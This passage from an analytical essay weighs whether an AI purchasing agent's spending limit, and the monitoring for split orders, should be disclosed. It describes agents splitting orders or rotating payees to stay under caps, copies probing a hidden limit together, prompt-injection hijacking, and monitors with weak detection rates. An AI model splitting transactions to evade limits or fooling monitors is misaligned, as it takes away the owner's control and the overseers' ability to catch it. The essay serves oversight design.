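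With a $500 cap built into the refund tool, no refund above that amount went through in 60 trials. Without the cap, the agent issued a refund in 54 of 60 trials. The cap prevented large refunds but didn't reliably make the agent ask. In nine trials, the agent issued a smaller refund that the customer hadn't accepted, and in three others it didn't pass the request on properly. It tried to exceed the cap only once, so in most of the nine cases it apparently had the cap figure already and refunded what the cap allowed.

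The test never hid the cap, so it doesn't show that hiding it would have worked better. An agent that didn't know about the cap might have tried $1,200, been refused and then tried a smaller amount. The researchers instead suggest requiring a record that the customer has accepted a partial refund or that a manager has authorised it. For the wedding supplies, an exact shopping list in the agent's mandate would serve a similar purpose.

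Another remedy is to base the limit on something that splitting doesn't change. IMDA describes how the software company Dayos sorts requests to its IT department by how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone can undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for 30%, and doesn't touch the other 10%. The café owner could require approval for anything the supplier won't take back, whatever it costs. Disclosing that rule wouldn't give the agent a figure to stay under, although the agent might still misjudge whether it can return the goods.

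### Many copies at once

A person who learns about a limit can misuse it only as fast as one person can work, but an operator can run many copies of an agent at once. If a restaurant chain gives the copy at each of its 40 branches a separate $500 limit, each copy could place a $450 order without anyone's approval, for a total of $18,000.

The copies wouldn't have to communicate to do this. Mills warns that financial firms' reliance on similar models could lead to correlated behaviour. The same reasoning applies here, since copies of one model with the same instructions are likely to make similar choices. If one splits orders in response to the limit, many may do so.

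A shared budget would solve most of this problem even if every copy were told the limit. The chain could allow $500 for each order and $5,000 a day for all branches together. To enforce the daily limit, the payment system has to recognise which copies belong to the chain. IMDA recommends giving every agent its own verifiable identity, linked to a supervising agent, a person or a department. Mills notes that the UK neither requires agents to verify themselves nor keeps a register of their operators.

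Hiding the limit from copies of an AI agent may not help much, because they can pool what they learn. If the limit is a whole number of dollars below $1,000, 19 copies could place orders at $50 intervals from $50 to $950 and narrow it down to a $50 range in a single round. A person making one attempt after another would have to wait for each result. But if the limit were $500, ten of the 19 orders would go through, and somebody would have to pay $2,750 for the goods or cancel the orders.

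In a July 2026 test, agents shared what they learned, and their main aim seemed to be to understand a hidden scoring rule, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems.

The similarity between copies also helps the operator. When the operator discovers that they split orders, it can change one set of instructions or retrain one model, whereas a bank that wants its customers to stop splitting deposits has to reach each of them separately.

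### Which assumptions from finance still hold?

A bank hides its alert thresholds from people who may be working against it. The café owner set the $500 limit for an agent that is supposed to help her, so she has less reason to hide it. She has more reason if somebody could hijack the agent, for instance by prompt injection, because a hijacker who knew the limit could make the agent repeatedly buy $499 of worthless goods from his own shop. But he could also find the limit by trial and error, so a total budget and a list of approved shops would protect her better than secrecy.

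The launderer in the earlier model made smaller deposits because he feared losing money. An agent has no money or freedom of its own to lose. Blocking one copy may stop it, but won't change how the others behave unless somebody updates them. An agent's behaviour therefore has to be influenced mainly through its training and its operator's liability.

Suppose an operator trains an agent on simulated purchases. The agent scores 1 point for completing a purchase, loses 0.1 for interrupting the owner, and loses *P* points if a check catches it splitting an order. If the check catches a share *q* of splits, the average scores are

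asking: 1 − 0.1 = 0.9

splitting: 1 − *qP*

Training favours asking only if the penalty *P* is greater than 0.1 / *q*, where *q* is the detection rate. Srivastava and Paul's detector caught 53% of the simulated cases in which agents split payments to stay under a limit. At that rate, any penalty above about 0.19 points would be enough. But the detector caught none of the cases in which agents rotated between payees, and no penalty works if *q* is zero. An agent trained against such a detector might learn to spread its payments across four suppliers.

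During training, however, the operator can count every split without a detector, because it sets the simulated tasks and so knows that the $1,800 of supplies belongs together. Banks and police never have such a complete record of offences. Lin and colleagues found that training can improve budget awareness, so it could plausibly also teach agents to ask for approval, though that is a different skill.

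Whether the operator makes the effort depends partly on who pays for the agent's mistakes. Mills says that how liability is allocated directly shapes how firms behave. If the operator has to reimburse the owner for splits she didn't authorise, it has a reason to add orders together. If she bears the loss, the operator may prefer an agent that completes purchases quickly and rarely interrupts her. IMDA says that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do.

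The fairness argument also applies to AI agents, at least for the people an agent serves or deals with, whether or not an agent itself can be treated unfairly. The café owner can't consent to a limit she doesn't know, and IMDA recommends letting users choose the amount above which an agent must ask them. GoCardless' *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* describes a survey by the payment company in which 64% of UK consumers were open to letting AI manage their recurring payments if they kept control over limits or final approval. GoCardless has a commercial interest in the result, and people may not act as they say they would in a survey.

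People on the other side of a transaction should also know that an agent's authority is limited and that a person can approve more, though they don't need to know the agent's exact cap. Otherwise, the customer who wanted $1,200 back might accept $500 because she thinks it is the company's final offer. IMDA advises companies to tell users what an agent may decide and whom to contact if they disagree. It cites the software company Workday, whose factsheets list what its personnel agents can't do, such as decide on promotions.

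### Four designs

An operator can choose whether to disclose an AI agent's spending limit and whether to disclose the rules for when staff check for purchases split to stay under it. For example, staff might review an account when the agent places three or more orders with one supplier within 24 hours.

| Design | Agent | User | Operator | Merchant | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Limit and monitoring rules | Limit and monitoring rules | Limit and monitoring rules | Limit and monitoring rules | Limit and monitoring rules |
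| Hide everything | Neither | Neither, unless she set the limit | Both | Neither | Both, if it inspects the operator |
| Publish the limit but not the monitoring | Limit | Limit, and that monitoring exists | Both | Whether the agent has authority for the order | Both, if it inspects the operator |
| Publish the purpose and forbid splitting | Limit, its purpose and the ban | Limit, its purpose and the ban | The same, plus which orders it adds together | Whether the agent has authority for the order | The rule, and records of how the operator applied it |

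Publishing everything would let outsiders check whether the rules are sensible and whether the operator applies them equally. But an agent that knew the monitoring rule could place two orders on Thursday and two on Friday to avoid triggering it, and a merchant could advise it to do so.

The café would gain little from hiding every limit. The agent can't plan, the owner may not know what she has authorised, and the wedding order shows how an agent could still end up splitting. A hidden limit makes more sense as a second defence against a hijacked agent, set far enough above the limit the agent knows that an honest agent would rarely reach it.

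Publishing the limit but not the monitoring is close to what banks do with the public $10,000 threshold and their confidential alert thresholds. IMDA separately recommends telling users what an agent may do and setting alert thresholds for events such as too many repeated actions in a short time. It doesn't say these thresholds should be secret.

This design's weakness is that monitoring for splits isn't very accurate. Srivastava and Paul's detector caught 90% of payments above an agent's limit but only 53% of split payments, and it flagged 6.5% of honest sessions. At these rates, if an agent carried out 1,000 shopping tasks and split the order in ten of them, the detector would catch about five of the ten and wrongly flag about 64 of the other 990. A reviewer would have to check 13 or 14 alerts for each real case. The 53% is uncertain by about 19 percentage points because Srivastava and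 Paul tested only 30 sessions with split payments.

An operator might do better by reading what the agent writes while planning. Srivastava and Paul tested two detectors on the sentence "I'll split this into three payments to stay under the per-transaction limit". A widely used security scanner, which looks for attempts to break an agent's safety rules, gave it a score of 0. A language model acting as a judge gave it 0.95, but also wrongly flagged 13.3% of honest sessions. IMDA cautions that an agent's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions, so an agent could split an order without writing such a sentence.

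Under the fourth design, the owner tells the agent, "Ask me before you commit more than $500 to one purpose, however many orders it takes. I want to check large purchases before we owe anybody money." An agent that follows this instruction must ask about the $1,800. The owner's reason also helps the agent with cases the number doesn't cover, such as an order for $300 that commits the café to another $300 every month.

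Like any cap that exists only in instructions, this one needs software to enforce it, as IMDA also recommends. The operator's software can enforce it by adding up every order linked to the wedding. That will sometimes interrupt an agent with a good reason to split a purchase, for instance if four suppliers each have the best price for one item. Such a false positive causes little inconvenience, because the owner can approve all four orders at once.

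I think the best arrangement for the café combines the last two designs. The agent and the owner know the limit, its purpose and the ban on splitting. The operator adds up the orders and keeps the exact settings of its other monitoring secret from the agent and the merchants. If those settings lead to more than a review, such as suspension of the owner's account, she should get the facts behind the decision and a chance to respond.

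The regulator doesn't need to know every café's limit in advance. Mills argues that consumers and regulators need to be able to find out what an agent did, on what authority, and with what result. For the wedding, that means a record of the owner's instruction, the four orders and any approval she gave. With comparable records from many operators, the regulator could also see patterns that no operator would see alone, such as agents from 50 companies starting to split orders in the week after an update to the model they all use.
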